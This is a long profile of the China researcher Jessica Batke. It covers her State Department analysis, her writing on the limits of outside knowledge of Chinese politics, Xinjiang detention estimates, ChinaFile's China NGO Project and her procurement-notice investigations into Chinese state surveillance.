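# Jessica Batke: from State Department analyst to investigations editor at ChinaFile

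## Education, government analysis and the move to ChinaFile

Jessica Batke is an American researcher and writer on Chinese domestic politics. She spent about eight years as an analyst at the US State Department and then eight at ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, where she covered China's law on foreign non-governmental organizations, police surveillance and internet censorship. The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government publish a great deal about their plans and purchases but very little about how they reach decisions. In much of her work, Batke reads what they publish and states what conclusions it can support. Human rights groups and defense analysts use her work. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019) refers readers to ChinaFile for the details of a much-quoted estimate, and the Australian Department of Defence's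 *The Looking Glass* (2022) cites an essay she co-wrote on the limits of outside knowledge about China's leaders.

Batke has a bachelor's degree in linguistics from Pitzer College in California and a master's in East Asian studies from Stanford University. She speaks English, Mandarin and German, according to *Jessica Batke*, a profile by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, where she is now a fellow.

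### The Bureau of Intelligence and Research, and Berlin

In 2009 Batke joined the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's intelligence office. Secretary of State George Marshall established INR in 1947, and it descends from the research department of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. The official page *Dept. of State Bureau of Intelligence and Research* describes it as the oldest civilian intelligence element in the US government. Its analysts do "all-source" work, using every kind of intelligence available to the government to write independent assessments for the department's policymakers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026) states that INR also coordinates with other agencies on what intelligence to collect and consults outside experts. According to an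 archived 2004 page, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Definition of the IC*, INR analysts then handled nearly two million reports a year and wrote about 3,500 assessments.

Batke analyzed Chinese social issues, including developments in Tibet and in Xinjiang, the northwestern region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. None of her INR reports is public. Her earliest publicly available work comes from her time at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, where she was a visiting academic fellow from February to July 2016 while still an INR analyst.

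Batke's essay from that stay appeared in June 2016 in Heilmann and Stepan's *China's Core Executive*, with a note that the views were her own and not necessarily the government's. In it, she disputed three common beliefs about Xi Jinping, who had led the Party since 2012: that the Party's agenda was his own, that he was concentrating power in his own hands, and that he was building a personality cult. She answered the first by pointing out that the Party had set out its goals in a 2012 report written under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. The anti-corruption campaign, which many observers saw as a purge of rivals, had also hit tens of thousands of officials with no connection to Xi or his associates.

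The second belief was based largely on Xi's chairmanship of several "leading small groups", committees that coordinate policy across Party and state bodies. Batke asked what another chairmanship adds when Xi already holds all the top posts, especially when other senior leaders sit on the same committee. Xi headed only a minority of the more than 20 groups the Party had publicly acknowledged. On the cult, the essay compares a 2015 *People's Daily* front page about Xi with a 2008 one about Hu that looks much like it.

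In the essay's key findings, Batke wrote flatly that Xi was "not the sole or even primary factor" behind the recent changes. In the body, she claimed only that the evidence left room for other explanations, and allowed that the Xi-centered one might turn out to be closest to the truth. Her evidence supports this weaker claim. That November, Batke also published a short article on open government in China with Matthias Stepan of MERICS and J. Breuer.

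### ChinaFile

Batke moved to ChinaFile in 2017. Her first articles there date from April, according to ChinaFile's *Jessica Batke* author page, and cover the new law on foreign NGOs, the subject of the magazine's China NGO Project. ChinaFile is a not-for-profit publication that depends on grants and individual donations, sells no advertising, and describes its editorial operation as "extremely lean". Its contributors are journalists, scholars and other experts inside and outside China, and it often publishes jointly with larger outlets. In its early days it was part of the Asia Society's Center on U.S.-China Relations, according to the Asia Society's *ChinaFile*.

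Susan Jakes is the magazine's editor-in-chief and a senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. She reported on China for *Time* from 2000 to 2007 and, according to her ChinaFile biography, broke the story of the government's cover-up of the SARS epidemic in Beijing in 2003. She later suspended her doctoral studies in history at Yale to join ChinaFile.

An event page from September 2022 lists Batke as "Senior Editor", while her ChinaFile profile, updated on January 11, 2023, lists her as "Senior Editor for Investigations". She therefore seems to have received the second title after her best-known investigation, "State of Surveillance", a 2020 study of government purchase notices.

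Batke's staff post ended in 2025. According to ChinaFile's current profile, as of November that year she was a senior fellow at ChinaFile, a non-resident fellow at the Global Public Policy Institute, a senior European fellow at the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and a senior associate fellow at MERICS. Her research now concerns internet censorship, the subject of the Locknet report she wrote with the computer scientist Laura Edelson. Several older profiles still online give her former job title. One of them, the Atlantic Council's undated *Jessica Batke*, also lists a nonresident fellowship there that is missing from the November 2025 list.

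### What outsiders can know about Chinese politics

On October 16, 2017, days before the Party's 19th Congress, ChinaFile published an essay by Batke and Oliver Melton on why observers keep writing about Chinese politics with more confidence than their knowledge allows. Melton was then an INR analyst working on the Chinese economy, according to his ChinaFile biography. They expanded the doubts in the Berlin essay into a criticism of the whole field of analyzing elite Chinese politics from outside.

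Batke and Melton noted that five-year plans, government datasets and official newspapers reveal a good deal about Chinese policy, but outsiders cannot see the deliberations behind it and fill the gap with assumptions. One common judgment is that Xi was strong and Hu weak because Xi carried out ambitious reforms and Hu did not. Batke and Melton compared this to watching three men, each behind an unmarked box. Two lift their boxes, and the third takes hold of his but does not lift it. He may be weaker, his box may be heavier or have a bomb inside, or he may never have meant to lift it. To infer strength from results, an observer has to know what each leader wanted and how much resistance he met, and outsiders know neither about Chinese leaders.

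They made a similar case against sorting officials into factions by their résumés. Observers often placed Liu Yunshan, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, in the camp of the former leader Jiang Zemin, although his career fitted the rival Communist Youth League group better. Working together may also create a grudge as easily as a bond. They did not reject the method, and cited research by Franziska Keller, who found that an official's past and present coworkers predict promotion better than a shared university does. They worried more about "layering", a term from intelligence analysis for using each conclusion as an assumption in the next, which makes the whole argument look firmer than any of its parts.

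Batke and Melton also forecast, with "very little confidence", that the Congress would break no major taboo, such as the unwritten age and term limits for the Standing Committee, and would present Xi as firmly in command. They were roughly right. Five months later, though, the national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which let Xi stay in power longer. That supports the observers who had seen a personal bid for power all along, though it does not prove them right about each earlier sign. Batke and Melton would rule out a possible motive only on direct evidence, such as leaked memos, which outsiders almost never get. Their essay therefore gives little help to readers who have to act on a judgment and need to know which explanation is likelier.

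Its list of questions has still proved useful elsewhere. Within weeks, Joann Pittman applied them to religious policy in ChinaSource's *We Don't Know "Nuthin'"*, asking whether the removal of church crosses in Zhejiang Province had really started a national campaign or just reflected one local official's annoyance.

Batke was similarly cautious in a 2018 paper for the *China Leadership Monitor*, a journal on Chinese elite politics. *Central and Regional Leadership for Xinjiang Policy in Xi's Second Term* examines who was behind the sudden mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Batke concluded that policy had already been moving this way before Chen Quanguo, the obvious candidate, became the region's Party secretary in August 2016, and that he might be responsible only for "the last feverish mile". She credited him with the dense network of small police stations that he had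 earlier built in Tibet. But she found that the term "counter-extremism", absent from the regional government's annual reports from 2008 to 2013, appeared twice in 2014, three times in 2015 and four times in 2016, all before Chen arrived. The word count shows a change of emphasis but not who ordered it, which Batke left open. In her tables of officials, she put a question mark wherever she had inferred a committee seat from a job title.

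### Finding the camps and counting the detainees

A footnote in that paper cited some estimates of more than 100,000 detainees. By August 2018, a United Nations committee was speaking of a million, and Chinese representatives were telling the committee that no "re-education centers" existed. Batke wrote two articles for ChinaFile on the evidence, the first about whether the camps could be located and the second about the number of detainees.

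The first, ChinaFile's *What Satellite Images Can Show Us about Re-education Camps in Xinjiang*, published on August 23, 2018, is an interview with Shawn Zhang, a law student at the University of British Columbia who had taught himself to find the camps on Google Earth. Zhang started from public tender notices, in which local governments seek bids for building work. A notice gave an address and often the floor area, which he could compare with the buildings in the satellite image. He then looked at the fencing. Ordinary schools usually had a metal fence around the edge, whereas camps had high solid walls and razor wire around the buildings inside the compound. Prisons had heavier walls and several more layers of wire. Some vocational schools had no inner wire in images from two or three years before but a great deal of it by 2018, so Zhang concluded that the authorities had converted them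 into camps.

Batke printed a translation of one of the notices, dated April 26, 2017. It was a call for designers for a "legal education through transformation school" in Shufu County, with the county's justice bureau as the client. The project included 26,855 square meters of new building and 35,000 square meters of extensions, at a cost of about 140 million renminbi. One of the listed locations was behind the new detention center.

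She also asked Zhang how sure he was of any given site. He said 90 percent for most of the camps on his blog, for which he had a notice, a news report or a photograph to go with the image. For others he had only the image. His method missed camps in converted buildings. Documents from Makit County mentioned one new camp and five in old buildings, and he could find only the new one. Officials had also begun deleting notices. Batke told readers that many of the findings could not be independently verified because access was restricted. But a team of camp investigators wrote for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that it had learned to recognize further sites from a set of locations that included Zhang's.

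The second article, *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?*, appeared on January 8, 2019, and MERICS republished it. In it, Batke traced the figure to two separate estimates, each extrapolated from a small or incomplete sample.

Adrian Zenz, a social scientist at the European School of Culture & Theology, made one of the estimates of how many people were detained in Xinjiang. He used a document that Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile media organization in Turkey, said came from Chinese public security authorities. It showed about 892,000 detainees in 68 Xinjiang counties as of spring 2018, but several large population centers were missing. Zenz believed that officials detained a smaller share of Muslims where Han Chinese were the majority, so he did not apply the document's average to the missing areas. In 27 counties with overwhelmingly Uyghur, Kazakh and Kyrgyz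 populations, the document showed 693,273 detainees, which he calculated was 12.3 percent of adults. He rounded this down to 10 percent for minority-majority areas, halved it to 5 percent for Han-majority ones, and applied the two rates across the region. This gave just over one million detainees, the top of a range he considered reasonable, which started at several hundred thousand.

Batke's figures for this step are inconsistent. She gives the adult population of the 27 counties as 4.45 million, and 693,273 is 15.6 percent of that, not 12.3 percent. Either a number is wrong or the percentage is based on a different population. The discrepancy does not inflate the estimate, since Zenz went on to use 10 percent, but the article was meant to pin down details like this.

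Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a nonprofit in Washington, based the other estimate on interviews. Between mid-2017 and mid-2018 it spoke to eight Uyghurs from eight villages in southern Xinjiang, who each estimated how many people in their village had been taken away. The rates ranged from 8 to 20 percent and averaged 12.8 percent. The group also rounded down to 10 percent, which gave 660,000 detainees in the rural south, and then assumed the same rate for all of Xinjiang to reach 1.1 million. This extrapolation is much weaker than Zenz's, because eight people are not a random sample and the last step applies a rate from the south, where about four-fifths of the population is Uyghur, to the north, where a quarter is. The two studies also agree less closely than they seem to, because Zenz's 10 percent is a share of adults and the group's is a share of village residents.

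Batke also cited other kinds of evidence. Local officials had told Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, of detention quotas of 10 percent in one village and 40 percent in another. Architects consulted by the BBC thought that a single camp at Dabancheng could hold between 11,000 and 130,000 people. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had measured 2.7 million square meters of floor space at 28 sites. Batke calculated that if a tenth of that space were dormitories, with 1.5 to 2 detainees per square meter, those sites alone could hold close to half a million people. The density figure came from Zenz, so her calculation is not a fully independent check on his work, and floor space indicates how many people the sites could hold, not how many were detained there. She called the estimate of a million detainees "credible" because much of the information came from local people, many of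 them officials, who took risks to pass it on. She would not call it precise, partly because it was often unclear whether an estimate covered everyone ever detained or only those inside at the time.

Others argued about the number less carefully. Ajit Singh and Max Blumenthal attacked both estimates in The Grayzone, mostly by going after the people who had made them. The China Project's *Taking China's counterterrorism narrative — but also the scale of arbitrary detentions — seriously* defended the estimates on the grounds that Zenz, the rights group, satellite images and government documents all led to the same conclusion. Batke had claimed less than that for the images and documents.

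Zenz raised his own estimate to 1.5 million in March 2019 and later to about 1.8 million, as Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang's Internment Camps* reported. Stronger evidence came in May 2022, when he released a cache of internal police files. They included a transcript of a June 2018 speech by Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security. According to ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions in Xinjiang*, the speech supported a total of one to two million people interned by the late 2010s. It also indicated that Xi knew about the campaign and actively supported it. The speech was a rare example of the inside evidence that Batke and Melton had found missing in 2017.

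## The China NGO Project, 2017 to 2022

Batke's first large task at ChinaFile was the China NGO Project, a website that helped foreign nonprofits understand the Foreign NGO Law. When the law took effect on January 1, 2017, officials had left many of its rules unexplained. Groups that had worked in China for years were unsure whom to ask for permission and what papers to bring. The project's first posts date from April 23, 2017, and Batke was still running it in October 2021, according to an NYU Law event notice (2021).

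### The law and its two routes

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on April 28, 2016, with 147 votes in favor. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities* lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the principal drafter. The law put the ministry in charge of registration. In an interview for The China Project's *How China regulates foreign non-governmental organizations*, Batke called the choice of the police the first sign that this law would be fundamentally different.

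Until then, foreign groups had answered to the Ministry of Civil Affairs, under rules that most could not or would not follow. Only 29 had offices registered with the ministry in 2015, according to a ChinaFile fact sheet. Most worked in a legal gray area, many as registered companies. The government linked the new law to its counter-terrorism, national security and cybersecurity laws, and passed a separate Charity Law for Chinese organizations.

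China's foreign NGO law applies to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits established outside mainland China, according to the Beijing Public Security Bureau's official English text, *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018). Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan therefore count as foreign. Foreign groups may work in fields such as education, health, the environment and poverty relief, but may not engage in or fund political activities, which the law does not define. Foreign schools, hospitals and research institutes that cooperate with Chinese counterparts come under other rules.

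A group that wants a lasting presence in China must register a representative office. It first needs a Professional Supervisory Unit (PSU), a government or government-affiliated body that agrees to sponsor it and oversee its work. The police publish a list of eligible bodies. Once a PSU approves, the group has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Every year the office submits a plan and a report, first to its sponsor and then to the police.

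A group without an office can file for a temporary activity, such as a training course or a grant. It needs a Chinese Partner Unit, which can be a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a social organization. The partner gets any necessary approvals and files the papers with the police at least 15 days before the activity begins. The activity can last up to a year, and all the money must pass through the partner's bank account. Formally, the filing only notifies the police, but the police can stop any activity they believe threatens national security or breaks the ban on political work.

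If a foreign organization works outside these two routes, the police can ban it for five years and, in serious cases, detain those responsible for up to ten days. Chinese people and organizations that knowingly take part face the same penalties.

### How the project worked

The site carried Chinese and English texts of the laws, official forms, news and a long list of frequently asked questions. In many of its first answers, ChinaFile acknowledged that the police had given no clear guidance, for example on how much detail an annual plan needed or what a PSU's oversight involved. The editors pieced answers together where they could. For example, they concluded from the law's article on bank accounts and a blogger's notes from a 2016 question session with the ministry that a foreign group probably could not pay an individual in China directly.

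They also relied on people at NGOs, many of whom would speak only anonymously. ChinaFile normally names its sources where it can, but the project granted anonymity on request. The editors knew each person's identity, but readers could not check the anonymous accounts themselves. The project looked for a second source for each claim and labeled claims that had only one.

ChinaFile published one such account from the first group to complete a temporary activity, a training program with a university in southern China. Preparation took about four months, mostly because the university needed approval from the department head, the school head and the international office. When the university contacted the local police, the officer seemed not to know what the paperwork was for. The group first sent part of the money as a test. It arrived about two months later, after the event, so the university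 had to cover the costs in the meantime. The group planned fewer events as a result, though it thought the new system might prove "more secure", since disagreements between government offices had previously led to last-minute cancellations.

The project also used such conversations to draw a flowchart of the two routes. ChinaFile's *Representative Offices Registration and Temporary Activity Filing Processes* (2017) shows that a Chinese partner may need permission from its own supervisors before it can file. If the supervisors refuse, the process stops without a police rejection because the police never receive the papers.

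Batke worked with Fu Hualing, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, on how far the law reached abroad. In *Granting Money to an Individual under the Foreign NGO Law* (2017), they imagined a small American arts charity that makes three grants a year to applicants of any nationality and has no operations abroad. Article 9 forbids a foreign group that has neither registered nor filed to fund anyone in mainland China for activities there, so the charity would seem to break Chinese law if it gave an artist in China a grant for a project there. Batke and Fu asked why a Chinese law should apply to such a charity, and left the question open. In practice the artist would run the greater risk, because the police can punish a recipient in China even when they cannot reach the donor.

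Batke and Amanda Bogan, the project's research assistant, wrote an article in May 2019 on what Hong Kong's proposed extradition law would mean for international nonprofits, according to Bogan's ChinaFile biography. Outside contributors covered related subjects. Elizabeth Plantan, then a doctoral candidate, compared the Chinese law with a similar one in Russia. Holly Snape explained how government rules at first held back Chinese civil society groups during the COVID-19 outbreak, and Bertram Lang argued that international groups needed a China strategy even without an office there.

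The project's statistics came from the ministry's website, which lists registered offices and temporary activities. The staff translated the entries, put them into searchable tables and assigned each one to one or more fields of work, such as education or trade. Once a year they checked their tables of temporary activities against the website. They missed two offices registered in November 2020 and later published a correction. They also changed the categories over time, adding "human rights" in 2018 after a Swedish institute filed for three activities with those words in their titles.

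### What the registrations showed

The government already knew most of the first groups to register. Sixty-two organizations had registered offices by April 24, 2017. In ChinaFile's *Approved Foreign NGO Representative Offices* (2017), Batke found that 34 of them had previously registered with civil affairs authorities, another 24 were trade or industry associations, and only four were neither.

By June 16 the total had reached 84 organizations with 97 offices. Batke reported in ChinaFile's *Which PSUs Listed by the MPS Are Not Yet Serving as Such?* (2017) that only seven of the 47 national-level bodies on the police list were sponsoring anyone. No environmental protection office had taken on a group, so Conservation International and the Energy Foundation had found sponsors among the forestry and economic planning authorities. Batke suggested that slow procedures, fear of the risk or a lack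 of applicants might explain the small number of sponsors, but the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

The police registered 291 offices in 2017, 127 in 2018, 82 in 2019 and, by the project's original count, 49 in 2020, according to ChinaFile's *A Look Back at Foreign NGOs in China in 2020* (2021). ChinaFile's *No Foreign NGO Representative Offices Registered in May* (2020) attributed the decline partly to the fact that most groups that wanted an office had already tried to open one, so the decline does not show that the police were becoming stricter. Other groups had left or chosen temporary activities, which rose from 509 in 2017 to 1,020 in 2019 before falling to 767 in the first year of the pandemic.

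Trade and industry groups made up nearly 80 percent of the new offices registered in 2021, according to the project's closing note, ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China’s Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). At the end of 2020, such groups made up about half of all registered foreign NGOs. About half of all temporary activities involved education, and groups from Hong Kong started about half.

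In the closing note, the editors also compared the law's first spring with its sixth. Foreign groups began 49 temporary activities in May 2017 and 32 in May 2022. The June figure fell from 48 to 22 between the same years. The editors did not know whether the decline would last. The pandemic, and especially the Shanghai lockdown, had disrupted many groups' plans, and the police might have been late in publishing the filings.

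Late publication is a serious problem for the June figure. The project stopped collecting data on June 30, 2022, so activities that began late that month had almost no time to appear on the website, while those from 2017 had five years. But 2017 is also a low starting point, since groups were only beginning to use the procedure. A comparison with 2019 would probably have shown a steeper fall.

### What the data left out

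The ministry published the names of groups whose applications succeeded, but not of those that failed to find a sponsor, gave up or never applied. ChinaFile stated in its answers to common questions that it knew of no group that the police had explicitly refused to register. But an application could easily stall before it reached the police, so the lack of known refusals is weak evidence of how many groups the law kept out.

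No one had a reliable count of the foreign NGOs in China before 2017, and estimates ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. In ChinaFile's *We Know the Statistics, but What Do They Mean?* (2018), the project tried to work around this by using as a baseline a directory of international groups compiled by China Development Brief, a publication on Chinese civil society. Transparency Initiative's *Is Civic Space in China Shrinking?* later noted that the project's data showed no conclusive trend toward a smaller civic space, and that historical data were hard to find. The lack of a trend is weak evidence that civic space had not shrunk, because the data never included the groups that the law shut out.

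Batke described these problems herself in a January 2020 ChinaFile article on the law's first three years, writing that the figures "show only successes". The successes also involved fewer organizations than the totals suggested, since 420 organizations ran the 511 registered offices and 724 had carried out all 2,392 temporary activities. Only one of those activities explicitly concerned LGBTQ issues, and 25 concerned labor. Batke thought it unbelievable that so few groups would work on these subjects if they were free to choose. She had no count of groups turned away, so she was inferring this from how few activities there were. The inference was reasonable, because the government also denied legal status to Chinese groups in these fields, which cut them off from foreign grants.

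She was less sure what explained the offices' geographic distribution. Tibet had one foreign NGO office, which she attributed to political sensitivity. Guizhou and Jiangxi, two populous provinces, also had one each, but she could not tell whether foreign groups had no interest, Beijing had discouraged them, or the local police did not want the work.

The article ends with Batke expecting any changes under the current leadership to leave foreign groups with less room. She also agreed with the law professor Mark Sidel, who had said in ChinaFile's *Give2Asia webinar* (2018) that the law was an almost complete success for the ministry. In April 2017 she had written that the law had "yet to bear fruit" as a way of supervising some groups and excluding others. *China’s Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* gives a milder account, in which the police were more accommodating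 than people had feared and foreign groups did not immediately leave in large numbers. Both accounts may be right, since the police could be helpful to the groups they admitted while other groups never gained admission.

### Neutrality and Batke's own views

ChinaFile described the project as neutral on NGOs and how governments should regulate them. Batke gave her own views in Asia Society's *The Uncertain Future of Civil Society in China*, an interview from around January 2018. She said the law might benefit some Chinese groups. Foreign funders had sometimes imposed their own goals and values, and with more money now available inside China, groups could turn to work that mattered more to them. But she considered it "inherently problematic" for any government to cut off contact between its citizens and people in other countries. Chinese groups also stood to lose foreign expertise and money.

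The benefit she described depends on whether a group can replace its foreign funding. Batke moderated a public discussion that month, published as ChinaFile's *Chinese Civil Society in 2018* (2018), in which Wang Yongmei, a specialist in NGO regulation, explained why many groups could not. Groups that provide services, such as care for the elderly, can register fairly easily and win government contracts. Groups that campaign for policy changes struggle to register, so they cannot take money from registered foreign NGOs and get little from the state. They have to switch to services or close. In CIPE's podcast *Democracy that Delivers #111* (2018), Batke similarly said the law provided a better framework but could badly hurt advocacy groups.

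Her opinions are in tension with the project's claim to have none, especially as the January 2020 article appeared on its own site. They could have influenced how she explained the gaps, for which she often had several possible reasons to choose from, but not the number of offices or activities, which anyone could check on the police website. The project's advisory council also included organizations with a stake in the law, among them the China Medical Board, an American foundation with a registered office in China.

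### Closure in 2022

The project closed on August 8, 2022, and ChinaFile kept the site online as an archive. The closing note has no byline, so its conclusions cannot be credited to Batke alone. The editors wrote that most questions about procedure had some sort of answer within a year or two, and that many of the others would never have a definite one. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) that many foreign NGOs still had significant trouble with China's foreign NGO law.

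The editors called the discretion that the law gave officials "a feature, not a bug". Local officials could limit which groups registered, where they worked and on what, without Beijing having to write those limits into law. The academic paper *Enforcing Boundaries* supports the idea that officials treat groups differently, arguing that a group's field, mission and existing ties to local officials all affect how much room it has. It is harder to establish whether Beijing intended the law to give officials this discretion. Batke had written in 2020 that it was impossible to separate local preferences completely from instructions from above, and the closing note gives no new evidence on the point. The law's vague wording is consistent with a deliberate plan, but also with a legislature leaving the details for the police to work out later.

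## Investigating surveillance through procurement notices

In 2020, while the China NGO Project was still running, Batke began to investigate state surveillance through procurement notices, in which Chinese government and Party offices seek bids for goods or services or announce the winning bidder. She had included one such notice in her 2018 interview about the Xinjiang camps. She now collected tens of thousands of them to find out what the police and other offices were buying to watch the public, and why.

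She worked on the first three investigations with Mareike Ohlberg, co-author of *Hidden Hand*, a book on the Party's efforts to influence politics and society around the world. By the time ChinaFile published *Holding Sway* in 2023, Ohlberg was a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

### What a procurement notice contains

National and local offices post their notices on the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website with records going back to 2001. A typical notice lists the buyer, the equipment or service, the budget, and how and when to bid. The site has a separate page for each stage, from the first announcement to the choice of a winner, so one purchase can have several notices. Some notices have attachments, occasionally hundreds of pages long, with contract templates, technical requirements and an explanation of why the office wants the equipment.

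Batke and Ohlberg chose these records because reporting inside China had become difficult. In the methodology for their largest study, they wrote that they had done no first-hand reporting there and had relied on the notices, discussions with experts and other research. The notices are often very specific, since bidders have to know what to supply. In one that ChinaFile cited, police in Luchuan County, Guangxi, asked for software that could detect wigs and fake moustaches.

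### Promega's DNA equipment

The first report, ChinaFile's *American Company Sold DNA Analysis Equipment to Security Officials in Xinjiang*, appeared on February 19, 2020. In 2015 the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps had announced a plan to buy the PowerPlex 21 system, made by the US biotechnology company Promega, through an authorized distributor. The Corps, a state organization with more than 2.7 million members, runs farms, industries, its own courts and some of the detention camps in Xinjiang. Its police wanted to turn trace DNA, the tiny amounts that people leave on things they touch, into records good enough for a national database. They said only PowerPlex 21 could do this, which let them skip competitive bidding unless someone objected within seven days.

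Promega gave no substantive answers to ChinaFile's questions, despite several calls and emails. After publication, it pointed out to ChinaFile that PowerPlex 21, which the headline had called a DNA sequencer, is instead a "forensics chemistry." ChinaFile corrected the headline and added a note.

The corrected headline still states that Promega "sold" the equipment, but the 2015 notice shows only a plan to buy it, and does not show how the police used it. Lawrence Kobilinsky, a forensic DNA specialist quoted in the article, said that such equipment has many ordinary uses but that no one can stop a buyer from using it to identify people by ethnicity. Later evidence supported the wider finding that Promega's products were reaching the Xinjiang police. The *New York Times* article *China Still Buys American DNA Equipment for Xinjiang Despite Blocks* (2021) reported that the police had signed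 four agreements with Chinese companies selling Promega equipment, the latest in May 2021. Batke followed up the report in March 2020 with a ChinaFile interview of Yves Moreau, a genomics professor who had been warning Promega since 2016 about how its products might be used.

### "State of Surveillance"

Batke and Ohlberg published their main study on October 30, 2020. For it, they listed keywords related to surveillance of public places, such as "facial recognition camera" and "Project Sharp Eyes", a national program begun in 2015 to cover key public spaces with video. A second list covered the offices responsible for watching the public, such as police bureaus, the Party's political and legal commissions, and offices that handle petitioners, who take complaints to the authorities. They looked for notices that contained a surveillance keyword and named one of these offices as the buyer.

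The search produced 76,375 notices posted between June 29, 2004 and May 19, 2020. Some of the purchases may never have gone through, so Batke and Ohlberg made a second set of 22,061 notices that announced a winning bidder. A computer program sorted the notices by place. About 7,000 in the larger set had attachments, and several hundred explained the purchase at length. Batke and Ohlberg used these to choose three places to study closely.

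Offices in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The awarded notices listed more than 8,500 agencies as buyers. Most were local police bureaus, and about a tenth were Party organizations. The number of awarded notices containing the phrase "human face" rose from one in 2009 to about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. Contracts that mentioned Sharp Eyes were worth more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020.

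Local governments still bought fewer cameras designed for facial recognition than other cameras. When Chongxin County in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, with three meant for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

### Xiqiao, Shawan and Harbin

Xiqiao is a town of about 300,000 people in the city of Foshan, Guangdong Province. In July 2019 its Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office, a Party body, issued a notice for what it called a "portrait perception network". The office wanted 300 cameras that worked with facial recognition software, along with lights, poles and rented fiber-optic cable.

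The planners reasoned that violence, robbery and arson all result from human interaction, so they wanted cameras wherever people went in daily life. They listed four basic needs (food, clothing, housing and transportation) and five "quality-of-life" needs (healthcare, finance, education and culture, entertainment, and leisure travel). They planned to put cameras at the entrances and exits of places that served these needs, including restaurants, grocery stores, bus stations, kindergartens, movie theaters and a martial arts gym.

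The planners also sorted places by how easily a camera could get a clear picture of each face. At "core" points, such as security checkpoints, people line up and pass one at a time. "Key" points, such as schools, hospitals and shopping malls, have wide passages and crowds moving in all directions. "Auxiliary" areas, such as sidewalks and scenic spots, often have no single entrance or exit and are harder to cover. Under the plan, a tourist taking the usual route up Mount Xiqiao would pass ten cameras, the last beside the statue of the goddess Guanyin at the summit. The town had already ordered more than 1,100 other cameras between 2006 and 2018.

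Facial recognition software compares each new face with those in a database. Notices from elsewhere show what officials wanted to happen after a match. The Luchuan police wanted up to five blacklists, each with its own type of alarm, and a Party commission in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999. Two counties in Gansu wanted to give everyone on camera a daily risk score, based partly on behavior such as entering an area for the first time. In several notices, officials in Guangxi and Beijing requested software that could tell whether a person was Uyghur.

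Batke and Ohlberg used Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, to examine how far the region differed from the rest of China. A 200-page feasibility study from 2017 called for 4,791 networked cameras in a county that had 484. Seventy were for facial recognition, including 50 for mosques, although nearly two-thirds of Shawan's residents are Han Chinese. The study also proposed a platform to give police footage from private cameras in hotels, gas stations and shops. Officials in Shandong, Fujian, Beijing and other places wanted similar platforms. Batke and Ohlberg concluded that Xinjiang used largely the same technology as other regions, but that the authorities there aimed it at whole ethnic and religious groups. ChinaFile's *Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions* (2020) later made the Shawan document available in Chinese.

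Police in Xiangfang District, in the northeastern city of Harbin, wanted predictive policing software, which uses past data to forecast who might commit a crime. Their 2017 notice called for one module that would track "key persons", people the authorities consider a potential threat, through their phones, train tickets and hotel stays. Another would map their daily movements and flag anything unusual. A third would learn from old case files on terrorism and violence, then classify "all people" to find those who might become involved in such crimes.

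The article cites the American Civil Liberties Union's objection that police records mainly show which incidents officers heard about and responded to, so software trained on them can reproduce police biases. Even software that was right 99 percent of the time would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every real threat if one person in 100,000 were a threat. The notice does not show whether Harbin's police ever got software that worked.

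### Strong ambition, fragmented systems

Batke and Ohlberg found that officials wanted to keep people under near-constant watch but did not have an all-seeing network. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and a system might lose track of its target at the county line. Local governments bought their systems separately, and even the police had several databases that were not necessarily linked. In 2015 the central government had complained of poor planning and data sharing. Beijing was trying to fix this in 2019 with a platform that would combine footage from about 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments.

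Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), warned in the same article that fragmentation is easily overstated. She saw some chaos but also "a lot of standardization", including industry alliances among technology companies. In her view, these projects would last years or decades and could be effective before they were perfect. Some of the article's own evidence supports her view of where the system was heading, since awarded notices mentioning shared platforms became more common every year through 2019. But an office that asks for a shared platform probably does not have a working one yet, which supports Batke and Ohlberg's account of the system as it stood in 2020.

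The article makes one claim that its evidence cannot support. It describes China's surveillance capabilities as "perhaps" the most agile, invasive and omnipresent in the world, but Chinese procurement notices provide no comparison with other countries. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* leaves out the "perhaps", and The China Project's *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* quoted the version without it.

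### What the notices can prove

The method's main limit is that a notice shows what an office wanted to buy, and sometimes that it awarded a contract, but not what it installed or how well the equipment worked. Batke and Ohlberg acknowledged this several times. They also cited Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights advocate whom the authorities found and detained in February 2020 after nearly two months in hiding. He had stopped using a cell phone but sometimes went outside, so facial recognition might have helped the authorities find him, though no one could show that it had.

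It is also unclear whose intentions the notices reflect. According to the methodology, intermediary companies manage the bidding for local offices, post the notices and create the attachments. A contractor may therefore have written Xiqiao's philosophical passages about human needs. Officials in different places also used identical wording, so they may have copied one another or followed a common template. The requested equipment is better evidence of what an office wanted than the reasons given in the attachment.

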